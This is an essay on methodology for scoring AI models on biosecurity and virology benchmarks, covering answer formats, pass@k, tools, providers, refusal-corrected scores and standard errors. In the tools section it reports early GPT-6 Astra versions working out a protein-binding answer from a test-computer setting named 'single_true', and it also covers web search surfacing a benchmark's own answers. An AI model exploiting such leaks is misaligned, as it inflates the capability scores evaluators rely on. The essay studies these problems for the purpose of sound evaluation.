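An easier format can hide a difference between models because it tests less of what they know. A single-select question has only one right answer to find, and a model can often find it by elimination. Two models that recognise the most obvious answer equally often will score the same, even if one is better at judging the other statements. A multiple-response question requires the model to judge every statement correctly. If each question had six statements and errors were independent, a three-point difference in accuracy on individual statements (about 84% for o1 and 87% for o3) would produce the nine-point difference in their scores (35% and 44%).

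Reed and colleagues suggest that the single-select version may have been saturated. A ceiling of 59% would be surprisingly low, though, and the tie may be partly luck. The two tests also differed in more than format, because OpenAI used an early version of VCT with slightly different questions, and different organisations ran them. Format is still the most likely reason that both models scored so much lower in SecureBio's test. SecureBio published its recommended method after the o3 report, so OpenAI wasn't ignoring established practice.

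An expert score from a different answer format than the model's is one sign of a format mistake. For example, o3's single-select score of 59% is almost three times the experts' multiple-response score of 22.1%, but about one and a half times their single-select average of 40%. The mistake is easy to make. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google DeepMind's chart for Gemini 2.5 Pro, they had to put a multiple-response expert score beside a single-select model score, as they acknowledge in the caption.

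Another sign is an unexplained fall in scores between reports. OpenAI has since adopted the multiple-response form, on which it reports 55.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model of June 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 55.78% for that model's successor. All three reports call the test "Multimodal Troubleshooting Virology", so a reader comparing the headline scores would conclude that OpenAI's models had become slightly worse at virology since o3.

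OpenAI also changed the format of ProtocolQA, turning 108 of the multiple-choice questions into short-answer questions, so the model has to explain how to fix a faulty protocol instead of recognising the fix in a list. OpenAI disclosed that this made the test harder and more realistic, and Reed and colleagues cite this disclosure as a good example. OpenAI had 19 scientists with PhDs take the new version, and their median score was 42%. Among the o3 and o4-mini models, only a version of o3 that could browse the web and had not been trained to refuse requests beat that median.

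The open-ended version still leaves plenty of room for higher scores. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.5% on it and GPT-6 Astra 41.36%, whereas by early 2025 Anthropic had stopped relying on the multiple-choice version to rule out danger. But open-ended answers need a grader, which adds another setting. SpaceXAI's scores for two Grok models on an open-ended ProtocolQA are about twice OpenAI's. Differences in the questions or the grading seem more likely to explain this than such a large gap in ability. Epoch AI warns that when a second language model grades the answers, the choice of that model can change the score considerably.

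### Repeated attempts

Evaluators usually ask each question several times, and they can combine the attempts in ways that measure quite different things. Suppose a benchmark has N questions, the model attempts each one n times, and it gets question i right c_i times. Mean accuracy is the average share of correct attempts:

mean accuracy = (1/N) Σ_i c_i / n

Pass@k counts a question as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. With n attempts to draw on, the usual estimate is

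pass@k = (1/N) Σ_i [1 − C(n − c_i, k) / C(n, k)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, are all wrong. If each attempt is independently right with probability p, pass@k for that question is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The other two methods choose a single answer from the attempts before scoring it. In best-of-n, a selector, such as a second model, gives each answer a rating s, and only the highest-rated answer counts. In a majority vote, the most frequent answer counts. Writing a_ij for the model's answer to question i on attempt j, and 1[·] for a function that equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise:

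best-of-n = (1/N) Σ_i 1[the a_ij with the highest s(a_ij) is correct]

majority vote = (1/N) Σ_i 1[the most frequent a_ij is correct]

A selector that picks an answer at random scores the same on average as mean accuracy, and a perfect selector scores the same as pass@n. Some people use "best-of-n" to mean pass@n, where the answer key acts as the selector, so a report should state how the evaluator chose the answer.

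Pass@k is misleading on multiple-choice tests because repeated guessing raises the score. On a four-option question, the chance of at least one correct answer in four independent guesses is 1 − 0.75^4, or about 68%. With ten guesses it is about 94%. Even on VCT's four-statement questions, four random guesses would give a pass@4 of about 23%, close to the average expert's score on the full test. Questions with more statements are much harder to guess.

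Pass@k can also hide differences between models, much as an easy format does. Suppose model A reliably answers 50% of the questions on a four-option test, model B reliably answers 70%, and both guess at random on the rest. Their mean accuracies are 62.5% and 77.5%, a gap of 15 points. Their pass@4 scores are about 84.2% and 90.5%, a gap of only about 6 points.

A majority vote doesn't reward blind guessing, but it helps only on questions where the model's most frequent answer is right. The first two rows below assume the model always gives either the right answer or one particular wrong answer.

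| Chance that one attempt is right | Mean accuracy | Majority vote, 5 attempts | Pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 68% | 99% |
| 40% | 40% | 32% | 92% |
| 25% (guessing among four options) | 25% | 25% | 76% |

With more attempts, the majority vote would approach 100% in the first row and 0% in the second, because voting removes random errors but makes consistent ones permanent. If a benchmark had equal numbers of the first two kinds of question, a majority vote would leave the score at 50%, while pass@5 would be about 96%.

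Human experts can gain from voting in the same way. On OpenAI's multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, an expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%, but the experts' most common answers scored 80%. OpenAI uses the 80% as its threshold, so a model's single attempt has to match the experts' combined judgement, a much harder standard than matching one good expert.

Pass@k makes more sense when the user can tell which attempt worked. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a hacking exercise, the model has to find a hidden piece of text called the flag, which it can't realistically guess. OpenAI ran 16 attempts at each challenge and reported that o3 solved 59% of the professional-level challenges, measured by pass@12. A challenge solved once in 16 attempts scores 6.25% under mean accuracy but 75% under pass@12, using the formula above. OpenAI describes its figure as pass@12 "over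 the best set of rollouts", meaning attempts. If it chose the most favourable 12, that one success would score 100%.

Even in cyber security, pass@k doesn't suit every threat. For CVE-Bench, a test of finding and exploiting flaws in web applications, OpenAI reports average success over three attempts. It wants to measure consistency, partly because defenders may notice an attacker who tries many times. Pass@k suits biology even less. Someone with four conflicting answers to a troubleshooting question may have to test each one in a laboratory, so a pass@4 score would overstate the help they get.

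A score can also combine partial credit from several attempts. ExploitBench, another cyber test, tracks 16 steps towards a working attack, and OpenAI counts every step that the model reached in any of five attempts. If one attempt reaches the first four steps and another reaches the first three and the fifth, the model gets credit for five steps, although each attempt reached only four. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI changed the rule so that reaching the final goal in any attempt earns full credit. OpenAI says this change and new infrastructure slightly raised scores, so results from the two reports aren't exactly comparable.

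Some products use extra computing in parallel before they return one answer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 Pro is the same model as GPT-5.5 with a setting that does this. In a comparison with another of its models, OpenAI puts the Pro setting's inference budget at roughly ten times the usual amount. An evaluator who asks each question once would record one attempt for either version, even though Pro uses far more computing. On WCB, SecureBio measured 63.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro, give or take about four points, and 56.2% for GPT-5.2 on the questions they didn't refuse. If GPT-5.2 Pro works like its successor, the setting may raise scores as much as a change in effort level does.

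The International Network advises evaluators to choose a method that fits what they want to measure and to name it in the report. For a multiple-choice hazard test, mean accuracy is the safest main figure. Evaluators who also report pass@k should put the score from random guessing next to it. They can get that score easily by running randomly generated answers through the scoring software, which also catches mistakes. If random answers to four-option questions score 68% when the evaluator expected 25%, the software is counting the best of four attempts.

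### Prompt and temperature

Even a simple benchmark has no standard prompt. Epoch AI compared how four software libraries run GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very hard multiple-choice science questions. Only two tell the model to think step by step. The default temperature is 0 in one library, 0.5 in two and 1.0 in the fourth.

Epoch AI then tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss at high reasoning effort. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant. Six points on this benchmark is about 12 questions, and scores varied by as much when Epoch AI repeated the same set-up. Epoch AI concludes that prompts usually have a small effect on modern reasoning models in simple benchmarks, although they mattered more for earlier models.

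This is good evidence against a very large effect, but a test of this size could easily miss an effect of two or three points, and many of the reasoning effects in published comparisons are no bigger than that. Meta's CWM also seemed to do better without its default system prompt, which suggests that some models are more sensitive to the system prompt than others.

The effect of temperature depends on how the evaluator combines attempts. At temperature zero, a model gives nearly the same answer each time, so pass@k falls almost to mean accuracy and a majority vote changes very little. The International Network attributes the remaining variation to causes such as batching, in which a provider processes several customers' requests together. The mix of requests in a batch can slightly change how the computer rounds its calculations, which can change which token the model picks when two are almost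 equally likely.

Prompt mistakes often produce answers that the scoring software can't read. Implementations of GPQA Diamond typically search the response for a pattern such as "Answer: B", so correct answers may earn no marks if the prompt doesn't ask for that pattern. The evaluator should count the responses with no extracted answer and read a sample of them. Failures that are more common at one effort level than another would distort the comparison between effort levels.

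Keeping tuning questions separate from the final test is hard on a small benchmark. The International Network suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the reported result. With VCT's 322 questions, that would leave 64 to 97 for the reported result, and each would count for more than one percentage point of the score. It may be better to tune the prompt on a different set, such as MBCT, and keep all of VCT for the final test.

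### Tools

Web search lets a model look up facts it never learned, so its score on a knowledge benchmark then depends partly on how well it searches and judges what it finds. Without search, a correct answer has to come from what the model learned in training, the question itself, or a lucky guess.

Search can raise a score in two ways, with different implications for safety. The model may find the relevant science and work out the answer, which a person with the same model and a web browser could also do. Or it may find the benchmark's own questions and answers. OpenAI calls this contamination and warns that it produces high scores without the ability the test is supposed to measure. OpenAI plotted only the results without browsing for its capture-the-flag tests, because a model could look up the solutions.

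OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test comes close to isolating the first effect, because OpenAI and its partner Gryphon Scientific never published the questions. Browsing raised the score by 7% for the o3 version that OpenAI planned to release and did not change it for o4-mini. OpenAI later said the test has 60 questions, so a gain of seven percentage points would be about four questions. The questions were chosen because their answers are hard to find without contacts or hands-on experience, so search might well help more on a test of published facts.

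A more recent result suggests that tools don't always matter. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol with and without Codex, OpenAI's coding-agent software. Such software, often called a harness or scaffold, gives the model instructions and tools and feeds the results back to it. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model scored 68% on WCB both with and without Codex. Without Codex, it scored about 54% on VCT and 60% on MBCT. OpenAI lists SecureBio's strongest results as 53.5% on VCT, 60.0% on MBCT and 68.3% on WCB. These match the scores without Codex, so the harness probably didn't raise any of the three.

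SecureBio's summary doesn't specify whether the model could search the web inside Codex, so this result shows the effect of one harness rather than of search. The result still contrasts sharply with coding tests. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix faults in real software, Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold alone moved scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model. Models need tools to edit files and run code, but a VCT question already contains the description and any image the model has to interpret.

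Tool access can also leak answers from inside the test environment. In one OpenAI test, the model received five candidate proteins and had to predict which would bind to a target. The model wasn't supposed to know that exactly one would bind, but OpenAI found in the transcripts that some early versions of GPT-6 Astra had worked this out from a setting on the test computer whose name included "single_true". OpenAI retired the test partly for this reason.

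Evaluators can reasonably leave tools on. SecureBio aims to test models as close as possible to how customers will use them, including their tools, and most people seeking help with a laboratory problem have internet access. The experts who took VCT could look things up, so a model without search was at a disadvantage. But a score obtained with search can change when the web changes, even if the model stays the same. Such a score also can't show whether removing a topic from the training data has removed the model's knowledge of it.

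The best solution is to run the benchmark both without tools and with search, and to label the two versions clearly. SecureBio already separates its question sets from its agentic tasks, in which the model has tools such as a code interpreter and, for some tasks, web search. For the version without tools, the evaluator should check that the logs contain no tool calls. For the version with search, the logs may contain a query that repeats the question word for word or a visit to a page that hosts the benchmark. Blocking such pages helps, but Epoch AI points out that someone has to keep updating the blocklist. Search queries can also expose private questions to an outside company, which is a serious drawback for a hazardous-knowledge test.

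### Serving

The same open-weight model can score differently depending on which provider runs it. Each provider has its own hardware, software and limits. Epoch AI tested five open-weight models on GPQA Diamond through different providers and found that every model's score varied by provider, some more than others. Epoch AI considers the choice of provider the biggest source of variation in evaluation results, especially for open models.

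One possible cause is quantisation, which means storing a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 50 at 4 bits. Rounding the weights introduces small errors, which may have little effect on easy questions and more on long chains of reasoning. Providers don't always disclose quantisation, and Epoch AI notes that the methods for detecting it require a correct copy of the model for comparison.

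Providers also set different limits on context (the total amount of text a model can process at once) and on response length. Gpt-oss-120b needed more than 32,000 tokens to complete GPQA Diamond properly, but several providers allowed fewer. Others cut off responses below their advertised limit, even though Epoch AI had requested enough tokens. Some returned empty or incomplete answers before reaching any limit.

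The fault most relevant to an effort sweep involved Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's model-hosting service. Epoch AI accessed it through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers. The reasoning effort setting for gpt-oss was lost on the way, so all three effort levels performed the same. An evaluator could have mistaken this for a plateau and concluded that reasoning didn't help, although nearly identical token counts at the three levels would have revealed the fault.

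Epoch AI's comparison overstates how much these problems would affect a careful evaluator. To measure the providers' reliability, Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and then marked them wrong, but it normally resolves such errors before publishing scores on its own benchmarking site. Faults that return a plausible but worse answer are more dangerous because they produce no error message. Epoch AI also found that providers served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3, so evaluators who test a model soon after its release face the greatest risk.

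The interface can affect scores even when the provider is the same. Epoch AI cites OpenAI's report that its newer interface improved results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 3%. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a difference of 23 percentage points on tau-bench, a test in which the model deals with a simulated customer. Both tests involve many steps, so the effect may be smaller on a benchmark where the model answers each question in a single step.

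Before running a hazardous-knowledge benchmark, an evaluator should try to reproduce a published score for the same model. GPQA Diamond is a good choice because independent results generally match developers' scores. The effort level, token ceiling and scoring method should match those of the published run. A single run can miss the published score by several points by chance, and Epoch AI says evaluators usually average 8 to 32 runs of this benchmark. The International Network recommends a similar check using the small set of questions reserved for early experiments. It suggests this set might contain only two to five questions, which is enough to notice empty replies but far too few to confirm a score.

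If the score is too low, the evaluator should look for errors, empty replies and responses that ended early, then try the developer's own service as a reference. Epoch AI warns that this service often has weaker data security guarantees than other providers. To avoid exposing private questions, an evaluator can run only the public benchmark on the developer's service, then choose a more secure provider that reproduces the score.

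A successful check covers only the parts of the setup that the public benchmark uses. A check with GPQA Diamond won't reveal a token limit that is too low for a harder test with longer answers. If the evaluator runs the GPQA Diamond questions as text, the check also won't show whether the provider handles images correctly. Most VCT questions include an image, so an evaluator running VCT should also reproduce a published score on a public benchmark with images.

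## Counting refusals

Ordinary scoring gives a model zero on a hazardous-knowledge question if it declines to answer because the subject looks dangerous, or if separate software blocks its reply. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, warn that readers often can't tell whether a low score comes from limited ability, weak elicitation or safeguards. A developer that publishes only the scores of a safeguarded model can make it look less dangerous than it would be if the safeguards failed.

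### Model refusals and content filters

Developers train models to refuse some requests, and the model does so by writing a reply that declines to help. A content filter is a separate program that screens the request, the reply or both. When it blocks an exchange, the interface usually returns a refusal code, often with no text.

Filters can cause most of the refusals an evaluator sees. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports that the filter blocked GPT-5.5 on 40% of 61 legitimate research tasks adapted from published papers, while the model itself refused 4%.

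A filter can also act at different stages of a reply. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on eight ordinary medical and biological benchmarks with extended thinking off. On one set of specialist exam questions, the model refused 305 times. In 266 cases the reply was empty, which suggests the filter acted before the model wrote anything. The other 39 replies contained substantial clinical reasoning, so the filter probably acted later.

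According to Anthropic's release documentation, Claude Opus 4.8 takes over when a request triggers Fable 5's safeguards. Okonkwo and colleagues found no sign of this in their logs, which list Fable 5 as the model for all 1,945 refusals. When a fallback does occur, the benchmark score mixes answers from two models, so an evaluator should record which model replied.

The model itself can still refuse questions when the filter is switched off for a test, and the evaluator has to account for those refusals in scoring.

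### Raw and refusal-corrected scores

A raw score counts every refusal as a wrong answer. A refusal-corrected score leaves refused questions out. If the model refuses a share r of the questions and gets a share a of the rest right, then

raw score = (1 − r) × a

refusal-corrected score = a

Suppose a model refuses 35% of the questions and gets 65% of the rest right. Its raw score is 42% and its refusal-corrected score is 65%. If it had answered everything, it would have scored between 42% (all the refused questions wrong) and 77% (all of them right). The width of this range always equals the share of questions refused.

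For its multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, OpenAI publishes both the raw score and the score if every refusal or "safe completion" (a cautious reply that doesn't fully answer) counted as correct. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 65% the first way and 83.8% the second. The difference implies that about 19% of its replies were refusals or safe completions that earned no marks in the raw score, which puts its refusal-corrected score at about 80%, the same as OpenAI's threshold. The same answers therefore fall 15 points short of the threshold, roughly meet it, or pass it, depending on the scoring rule.

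Counting refusals as correct is useful for ruling out danger. If a model still scores below the threshold, it would also have scored below it had it answered the questions it refused. A score above the threshold is much harder to interpret, because a model that refused every question would score 100%.

### SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5

SecureBio had access to two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. Its scores come from the later one, run at xhigh effort with the content filter off.

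| Benchmark | Checkpoint's score | Refused by checkpoint | Models with a higher refusal-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 52.0% | None | None |
| MBCT | 56.2% | None | Claude Opus 4, which refused over half |
| HPCT | 64.7% | 0.1% | Claude Opus 4, which refused over 90%, and GPT-5.4, which refused 35% |
| WCB | 53.2% | 4.9% | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2, which each refused about 16% |

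The checkpoint refused so rarely that the scoring rule hardly affects its scores, but the rule heavily affects the comparison models' scores. Claude Opus 4 answered fewer than one HPCT question in ten, so its score on the full set could have been almost anything. GPT-5.4's refusal-corrected score on HPCT was above 64.7%. If it was 65%, its full-set score could have been anywhere in the 42% to 77% range calculated above. The checkpoint's score is well inside that range, so the HPCT results don't show which of the two models has more of the knowledge tested.

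The WCB results support a firmer conclusion about one model, GPT-5.2 Pro. Even if it had earned nothing on the 16% of questions it refused, its 63.2% on the rest would have given it about 53% overall, level with the checkpoint. GPT-5.4 scored 57.2% on the questions it answered, but its lead over the checkpoint would disappear if it scored below about 32% on those it refused.

In describing these results, SecureBio gives the reasoning level only for the checkpoint, so a gap between the checkpoint and Opus 4 or GPT-5.4 could reflect different amounts of reasoning as well as different knowledge. The safety filters may also have differed. On a separate test of refusals, SecureBio notes that GPT-5.4's refusal rate includes the effect of these filters, which were off for the checkpoint. If the same was true on HPCT, the contrast between 35% and 0.1% doesn't show that GPT-5.5 itself is less likely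 to refuse.

Refusals don't explain every discrepancy. OpenAI later reported a WCB score of 59.7% for GPT-5.5, 6.5 points higher than the checkpoint's. If the checkpoint had correctly answered the 4.9% of questions it refused, it would have scored at most 58.1%, so something else must have changed. OpenAI had said the checkpoints differed slightly from the model it deployed.

### Why a refusal-corrected score can be biased

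Leaving out refused questions gives the right answer only if the model would have done equally well on them. If its accuracy on the refused questions would have been b, then

full score = (1 − r) × a + r × b

and the refusal-corrected score is too high by r × (a − b). In the example with 35% refusals, suppose the model would have got 45% of the refused questions right. Its full score would be 58%, seven points below the refusal-corrected 65%. A negative result means that the correction made the score too low.

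Refused questions on a hazardous-knowledge benchmark probably differ from the others. Models and filters presumably react most to questions about dangerous pathogens or detailed methods. Those questions may be unusually hard, but they may also contain familiar facts and alarming words.

Okonkwo and colleagues report that Fable 5 scored 79.7% raw and 96.6% refusal-corrected on MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Questions from the exam's first stage, which covers basic science, made up 92.3% of the questions it refused but only 45.1% of those it answered. The correction therefore removed far more basic science questions than clinical ones.

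The refused questions don't seem to have been especially hard. Fable 5 refused 222 questions and got 36 wrong. Three other models all answered the same 215 of those 258 questions correctly, and at least 179 of those 215 must be questions Fable 5 refused (81% of its refusals). Fable 5 would probably have answered most of the refused questions correctly too. This is reassuring about MedQA, but it's weak evidence about virology questions that experts usually get wrong.

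Okonkwo and colleagues conclude that Fable 5 matches or beats the other models on every benchmark once they exclude refusals. But they compare its accuracy on the questions it answered with the other models' accuracy on all the questions. A fairer method is to score every model on the questions that all of them answered, though this also fails when a model refuses too many. On RareBench, a test of rare-disease diagnosis, Fable 5 refused 99.4% of 1,122 cases, leaving only six answers to score.

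### Deciding what counts as a refusal

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), SecureBio's benchmark of biology refusals, uses a two-step method that also suits question sets. It first checks whether the interface returned a refusal code. If not, three language models vote on whether the reply contains the specific thing the user asked for. The three agreed on about 96% of the replies they judged.

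They also count an empty reply as a refusal if they can't recover any reasoning. An evaluator running an effort sweep should check for truncation before using that rule, because a model that hits the token limit while reasoning can also return an empty reply. Excluding that question as a refusal would raise the refusal-corrected score just because the model ran out of tokens.

Some replies refuse and help at the same time. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on protein-design requests. Half of the 18 it classed as frontier models showed a pattern of hedging but partly helping with the highest-risk requests, which a simple count of refusals misses. SecureBio saw similar behavior when the GPT-5.5 checkpoint worked on longer tasks with tools. On one task, every run contained a refusal statement, yet the average score was above zero. SecureBio's correction excluded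 all runs with such a statement, so that task had no refusal-corrected score. To measure what a model knows, an evaluator should also score the content that follows a refusal statement.

Refusal rates can change quickly. Marshall and colleagues retested four models in July 2026, weeks after the first run. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on prompts that a model should refuse rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, and nearly all its refusals now came from the interface instead of the model. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 67.2% to 52.3%. A change like that halfway through a sweep of reasoning settings could easily be mistaken for an effect of reasoning.

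The system prompt can also affect how often a model refuses. When Weidener and colleagues tried four alternative system prompts on five models, refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models, but by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other three.

### Refusals at different reasoning levels

No one seems to have published refusal rates at different reasoning levels on VCT, MBCT, HPCT, WCB or WMDP. xAI tested Grok 4 Fast's refusals with and without reasoning, but on other sets of requests.

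Extended reasoning probably has some effect on refusals. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) tested four reasoning models on clearly harmful and borderline requests, with up to 25 replies per request. Replies that followed from the same reasoning were much more consistent in either refusing or answering, so the content of the reasoning influences the decision. This doesn't show whether longer reasoning leads to more refusals or fewer, since it could make a model more cautious or lead it to conclude that a question is harmless.

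LatchBio found a preliminary hint that reasoning makes models more cautious. GPT-5.5 and Grok refused 14.5% to 19.6% of tasks with a concealed hazard when asked to judge whether the task was acceptable, compared with 13% when asked to do the task. But LatchBio changed the assignment rather than the reasoning effort, and filters had blocked so many tasks that the models themselves decided few of them.

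Published refusal rates can't easily fill the gap. In its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it runs safety evaluations, such as those for disallowed content, at the lowest reasoning settings it deploys, because most use happens at those settings. Marshall and colleagues ran their models at the highest settings available. A refusal rate measured at the lowest settings may not apply to a hazard benchmark run at maximum effort.

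A change in refusals can distort both kinds of score. Suppose a model gets 70% right on a benchmark's 80 ordinary questions and 20% right on its 20 harder ones. It answers all 100 with thinking off but refuses the 20 harder ones with thinking on, though its knowledge is the same in both settings.

| Scoring method | Thinking off | Thinking on | Apparent effect of thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 60% | 56% | −4 points |
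| Refusal-corrected | 60% | 70% | +10 points |
| Only the 80 questions answered both times | 70% | 70% | None |

Raw scoring makes thinking appear to lower scores, while the correction makes it appear to raise them a lot. Only the last row is right about the ordinary questions, but it leaves out the harder ones, where reasoning might have made the most difference. An evaluator should report all three comparisons, with the refusal rate at each level.

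### Versions trained to refuse less

The most direct solution is to test a version of the model that rarely refuses, which evaluators call "helpful-only" or "railfree". SecureBio defines this as a model with no system-level guardrails and no learned refusal behaviour. Switching off a content filter does not remove learned refusals. Developers control access to these versions, and SecureBio asks for one in its assessments, along with a version close to what customers will use. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation a representative launch checkpoint and one with reduced refusals.

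The difference can be large. With filters off for every version, the launch candidate of GPT-5.6 Sol refused one of SecureBio's biosecurity tasks outright, while the railfree version set a new high score on it. Refusals hid less capability on the question sets, since the launch candidate already beat every earlier model on VCT, MBCT and WCB.

Testing only the helpful-only version could produce a low score that understates what the released model knows. If the developer makes the helpful-only version by further training, that training may damage other abilities. If the developer instead branches it off before safety training, it may miss later improvements.

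An evaluator can check for this by running both versions at the same reasoning effort and comparing them on the questions that the ordinary version answered. Suppose the model that refuses 35% of the questions and gets 65% of the rest right has a helpful-only version that gets 60% of the answered questions right and 50% of the refused ones. The helpful-only version scores 56.5% overall, but its five-point drop on the questions the ordinary version answered suggests that it has lost some ability, if the drop is larger than chance would explain.

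Combining the ordinary version's answers with the helpful-only version's answers to the questions the ordinary version refused gives a score of about 60%. If the helpful-only version also lost five points on the refused questions, correcting for that loss raises the estimate to between 61% and 62%. Both figures estimate the model's knowledge better than the raw 42% or the refusal-corrected 65%.

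## Testing whether a difference between settings is real

If a model scores 52% with thinking off and 57% with thinking on, the extra five points may come from thinking or from chance. The model might have scored higher or lower on another equally good set of questions, and it may also answer the same question differently from one run to the next. An evaluator has to estimate both sources of error before claiming that a setting changed the score.

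### The standard error of a score

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a score. For questions marked right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for a single run:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / N)

where p is the score and N is the number of questions. For a score of 52% on VCT's 322 questions, the standard error is about 2.8 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 46.5% to 57.5%. On the 101 text-only questions, the standard error would be 5.0 points. Halving the error takes four times as many questions.

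This formula treats the questions as a random draw from an endless supply of similar ones, and the score as an estimate of how the model would do on that whole supply. The variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of the marks then has two parts:

total variance = Var(x) + E[σ²]

Here x is the model's long-run success rate on a question, and Var(x) is the variance of that rate across questions. E[σ²] is the average variance of the scores when the model answers the same question repeatedly. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls Var(x) data noise and E[σ²] prediction noise.

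Suppose a model always gets half the questions right and always gets the other half wrong. Every run gives exactly 50%, so there is no prediction noise, but a different set of questions could easily contain more of the kind it gets wrong. A model with a 50% chance on every question has only prediction noise. The standard error of a single run is the same for both models, but repeated runs reduce it only for the second. With K runs, it becomes

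SE = √((Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / N)

In one of Miller's examples, the model's success rates on individual questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Compared with a single run, two runs reduce the variance of the score by a third and four runs reduce it by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

A common mistake is to treat ten runs of 322 questions as 3,220 separate questions, which gives a standard error of only 0.9 points at 52%. This is too small, because repeating a question measures the model's accuracy on that question more precisely but gives no information about other questions. Treating related questions as independent also makes the standard error too small. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error tripled once he allowed for the grouping. A biology benchmark with several questions about the same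 experiment needs the same correction.

Such mistakes seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines underestimate standard errors by 40% to 60%.

The formula is also unreliable for very small question sets. If a model gets all 20 questions right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, although the model could easily miss the next question. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend other methods for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions and provide software for some of them.

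### What SecureBio's ± covers

SecureBio reports a VCT score of 52.0% ± 0.3% for the GPT-5.5 checkpoint, averaged over at least ten runs. It doesn't define the ±, but 0.3 points is so small that it can hardly include the error from the choice of questions. With ten runs, the full standard error would be at least 0.9 points, a minimum reached only if the model had the same 52% chance of answering every question correctly. Even in that case, SecureBio would have needed about 86 runs to bring the error down to 0.3 points.

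The ± therefore almost certainly describes variation between runs. If it is the standard error of a ten-run average, single runs typically differed from the average by about one point, and prediction noise made up only about 12% of the total variance. Averaging ten runs would then have reduced the full standard error from 2.8 points to about 2.6, and more runs would have reduced it very little further. SecureBio's figure is a good guide to how much the score would change if someone reran the same 322 questions, but not if they used 322 new ones.

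The ± may not mean the same thing for every model. SecureBio gives 63.2% ± 3.8% for GPT-5.2 Pro on WCB. With about 81 answered questions and ten runs, run-to-run error should be no more than about 1.7 points, so the ±3.8% probably comes from fewer runs or a different calculation. In developers' own reports, Reed and colleagues found labelled confidence intervals for VCT for Gemini 2.5 Pro but none for o3 or Claude Opus 4.

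### Why temperature zero doesn't solve the problem

Even at temperature zero, answers can vary because batching causes rounding differences. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the random seed doesn't remove this variation, because the seed controls only the sampling.

This variation can be large when a model reasons at length. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested models on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, always taking the most likely token. One reasoning model with 7 billion parameters had a standard deviation in accuracy of up to 9% on the 2024 AIME, or about three of its 30 problems. Using 32-bit numbers instead of a common 16-bit format almost eliminated the variation.

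Reasoning models varied more than the others. Their two most likely next tokens often had nearly equal probabilities, so a tiny rounding difference could change which token was chosen and everything after it. An evaluator may therefore need more runs with thinking on than with thinking off.

Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. Suppose a model's success rates on true-or-false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. The variance of a single run is 1/4 at both temperatures. Averaging repeated runs can remove two-thirds of that variance at 1, but none of it at 0. Scores at 0 vary less from run to run, but they are no better as estimates of how the model would do on similar questions.

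### Comparing two settings question by question

When an evaluator tests two settings on the same questions, the choice of questions affects both scores in much the same way. If the questions happen to be easy, both scores rise. The evaluator can remove this shared effect by comparing the two answers to each question instead of the two total scores.

Suppose an evaluator runs VCT once with thinking off and once with thinking on:

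| | Right with thinking on | Wrong with thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Right with thinking off | 143 | 24 |
| Wrong with thinking off | 40 | 115 |

The score rises from 167 right answers (51.9%) to 183 (56.8%), a gain of 5.0 points. If b is the number of answers that improved and c the number that got worse, the paired standard error is

SE_paired = √([(b + c)/N − ((b − c)/N)²] / N)

With b = 40 and c = 24, the standard error is about 2.5 points. Dividing the gain by the standard error gives a z-score of about 2.0, just past the conventional cut-off of 1.96. If thinking had no effect, a z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction would occur about 5% of the time.

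An evaluator who treated the runs as unrelated would combine their standard errors as √(SE_off² + SE_on²), get about 3.9 points and a z-score of about 1.3, and conclude that the gain could easily be luck. The paired method is more sensitive because 258 of the 322 questions had the same result in both runs, and their difficulty no longer adds noise to the comparison.

The paired result is still borderline. The 95% interval for the gain runs from about 0.1 to 9.8 points. By a sign test, 64 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 40 to 24 about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for significance. Running the benchmark again is more sensible than arguing about whether this result is significant.

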